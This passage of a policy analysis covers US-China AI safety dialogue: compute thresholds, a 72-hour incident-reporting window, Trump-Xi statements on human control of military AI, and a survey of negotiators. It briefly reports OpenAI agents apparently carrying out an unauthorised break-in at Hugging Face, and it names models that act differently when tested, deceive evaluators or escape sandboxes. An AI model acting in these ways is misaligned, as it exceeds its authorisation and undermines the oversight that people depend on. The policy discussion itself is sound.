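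Experts on both sides also face the same technical problems. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named two they could discuss without binding promises: measuring the risk that people lose control of a model, and testing models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he also asked how to build sandboxes (closed test environments) that actually confine these models.

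Developing a common test procedure looks like the best task for an informal channel, because nobody has to hand over a secret model. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) observe in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that almost all Chinese models are open. Laboratories in both countries could download the same model, run the same test and compare results, much as the heater engineers did. They should probably start with a test of confinement, since governments are likely to classify tests for biological weapons. CAICT created an opportunity for such work in July 2026, when it invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods of evaluating models.

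#### The compute band

The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed in July 2026 that international rules apply only to models that are trained with at least roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and have abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. GCSP reports that the group wants governments to review the compute range as algorithms improve and to limit the rules to four dangers: escalating cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control.

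The number is appealing because California, South Korea and one tier of Chinese guidance already use something close to 10²⁶. But a band doesn't specify where the rules start to apply. A model with 400 billion parameters would reach the bottom of the band at about 42 trillion training tokens and the top at ten times as many, so an official couldn't tell whether the rules cover one trained on 100 trillion. The group could fix this by attaching light duties to the lower figure and heavier ones to the upper.

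A single threshold may also affect the two countries unequally, as a single seismic magnitude did at Nevada and Semipalatinsk. DeepSeek's V3 fell far short of even the lower figure. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Yet China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmarks in October. If Chinese developers get similar abilities from less training, American officials will notice that the band covers more American models than Chinese ones.

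#### Incident notification

The same proposal includes a reporting window of about 72 hours for serious incidents. Its suggested list includes theft of a model's weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and behaviour outside intended limits, which could cover almost any software fault.

The draft should also count the 72-hour reporting period from when the developer discovers its part in an incident. By OpenAI's account, the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the 72 hours had started with the attack, they would have run out before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

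The two governments also need a separate rule for when one notifies the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says that both countries must first make their companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests notification whenever an autonomous agent gets unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A small group of experts could test both thresholds on twenty past incidents in an afternoon and show officials where the results differ.

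### What the governments agreed, and where it came from

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the talks shifted towards politics and trade. Radio China, in a report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, said the two sides had discussed technological risks and global governance, and China had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector.

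The IDAIS scientists showed their red lines to Chinese officials two months before the talks. This probably didn't bring the talks about, because Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2023 to hold them, and the Chinese account doesn't mention the red lines.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had by then dealt with AI and national security for about five years, so this is the official step it could most plausibly claim to have influenced. The case for its influence is weaker on the American side, because the Pentagon had already included human control of nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Unofficial talks may have helped Chinese leaders decide to affirm the same principle publicly, but no public record of their deliberations shows this.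 MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already favoured the policy for its own reasons.

Official talks resumed after Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model publicly. In mid-May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a dialogue, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors.

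The London signatories had made a very similar point, warning that within a year people with little technical skill would gain some state-level abilities to carry out cyberattacks. The London meeting ran from 17 to 19 April, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), so the scientists spoke about a month before Bessent did. But the Mythos announcement came before both warnings and could easily explain them.

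On 20 September Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that threaten national security. Five days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for global governance of AI but wanted the United Nations to play the central role.

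Experts had suggested incident reporting in Venice in 2024, and the Strategic Foresight Group suggested it again in July 2026. But California and New York had also put it into law, and governments have used hotlines since the Cold War. Nobody has found wording that the September announcement shares with an unofficial draft, or named an official who carried one. The experts have a better chance of shaping the details. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao, who works at the Tsinghua centre behind the Brookings dialogue, called for named contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures, none of which the governments had announced.

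#### An understanding without a text

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that they aimed to set up the direct channel for serious incidents. By early December, neither government seems to have published an account of a working session of the dialogue.

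The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His description of the agreement varied, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

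These would be different rules. If a general orders an attack and a drone then picks its own targets, the last version permits this because a human launched the operation, but the first seems to forbid it.

The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", and did not mention military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA found no written statement from the talks that included the understanding. The subject overlaps with the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, but there is no agreed text whose wording could be traced. Experts could write down the three American versions, add a fourth based on Xi's remarks, and ask officials from each country which one their president meant.

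### What former negotiators think is workable

In 2026 Kimmel, by then a fellow at GovAI, a research organisation on AI policy, polled people who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and people who were working on AI safety in Track 2 talks. He asked both groups to give each of twelve topics for an official dialogue two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility, meaning the chance that governments could make real progress on it, and one for value in reducing serious risks.

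The veterans of official talks and the Track 2 group both thought cooperation would be valuable, but the veterans rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility (presumably above the midpoint of the five-point scale). These were nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed a statement, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about almost every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

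When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: AI that helps people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. He thinks the first three ranked high because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. Open-source software was not among the four, although the veterans thought it feasible.

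The veterans have reasons for their pessimism. China suspended military and climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement soon failed. The incident channel could also fail because a call goes unanswered or because a definition depends on motive.

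The safety researchers may know more about the technology and less about diplomacy. They also have some stake in believing that their own meetings will lead somewhere. The sensible course for a drafting group is to let the researchers choose which dangers to address and let the former negotiators strike out any clause that has failed before. Kimmel's results are a reason not to open with a treaty that limits training. He warns that Beijing may see Plan A, a proposal that includes an agreed training pause by 2029, as a covert way to hold China back. A pause now would leave China behind, much as an early missile freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind.

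At the October Brookings event, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

### Objections and replies

A fair criticism of these talks is that the Chinese participants are too close to their government to speak freely. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and CAICT works for a ministry. The usual reply is that these ties make them worth talking to. Chan told the Brookings event that talks need a "green light from the top in China". Western participants may also be constrained by their employers, and one of the Shanghai signatories worked at Anthropic.

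Chinese experts have also raised the same worries within China's own system. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July of that year about losing control of self-improving AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, TC260, a Chinese committee on cybersecurity standards, lists self-improvement, deception of evaluators and escape from test environments as risks. IDAIS had discussed the first two since its Beijing meeting. The framework may be a better place to look for IDAIS's influence than the summit announcements, although the committee could have read the same published research. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to observe a model during training.

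Many Chinese officials suspect that safety talks are a way to contain their country, and some Americans have given them reason to. In his September essay, Dario Amodei called for both a slower pace and a block on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal along with its safety benefits. American hawks, in turn, suspect that China will talk for years to delay any binding rule.

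Some Americans are also openly interested in using the talks to gather information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said dialogue shows Americans China's successes and failures in AI. She asked whether they wanted to lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also justify a Chinese refusal to attend. MacCarthy and Schonander would lower the stakes by having each side describe its own methods, without making its conduct depend on the other's. Both sides could still gather information, but describing how to test a sandbox reveals less than listing the models that escaped from one.

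Export controls are harder to keep out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want them handled separately, and so does Chris McGuire, a former American official who favours tighter controls. But the Chinese delegation raised American restrictions in Geneva, and the Americans can't dictate what the Chinese consider relevant. The dispute has not ended the talks so far. On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, but the two governments still agreed on the dialogue that month. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

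The absence of developers is a more practical problem, because they will be the first to know about most incidents. A hotline between two ministries is little use if the company involved hasn't told its own country's ministry. Unofficial meetings have done better at including developers. The heads of Zhipu AI and RealAI signed in Beijing, as did ByteDance's head of research, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun signed in Shanghai alongside the Anthropic researcher. Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments two months after its chief executive signed the red lines. The timing suggests a connection, though the company may have had other reasons.

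A researcher's signature doesn't bind their employer, and access to some models remains restricted. Anthropic let 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to strengthen their defences, but none were Chinese, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Kimmel suggests starting with a request for public comment, as the US government did for its trade talks with China in 2026. Developers could then state publicly which safety practices they already support and which early signs of danger they would want the other country to report.
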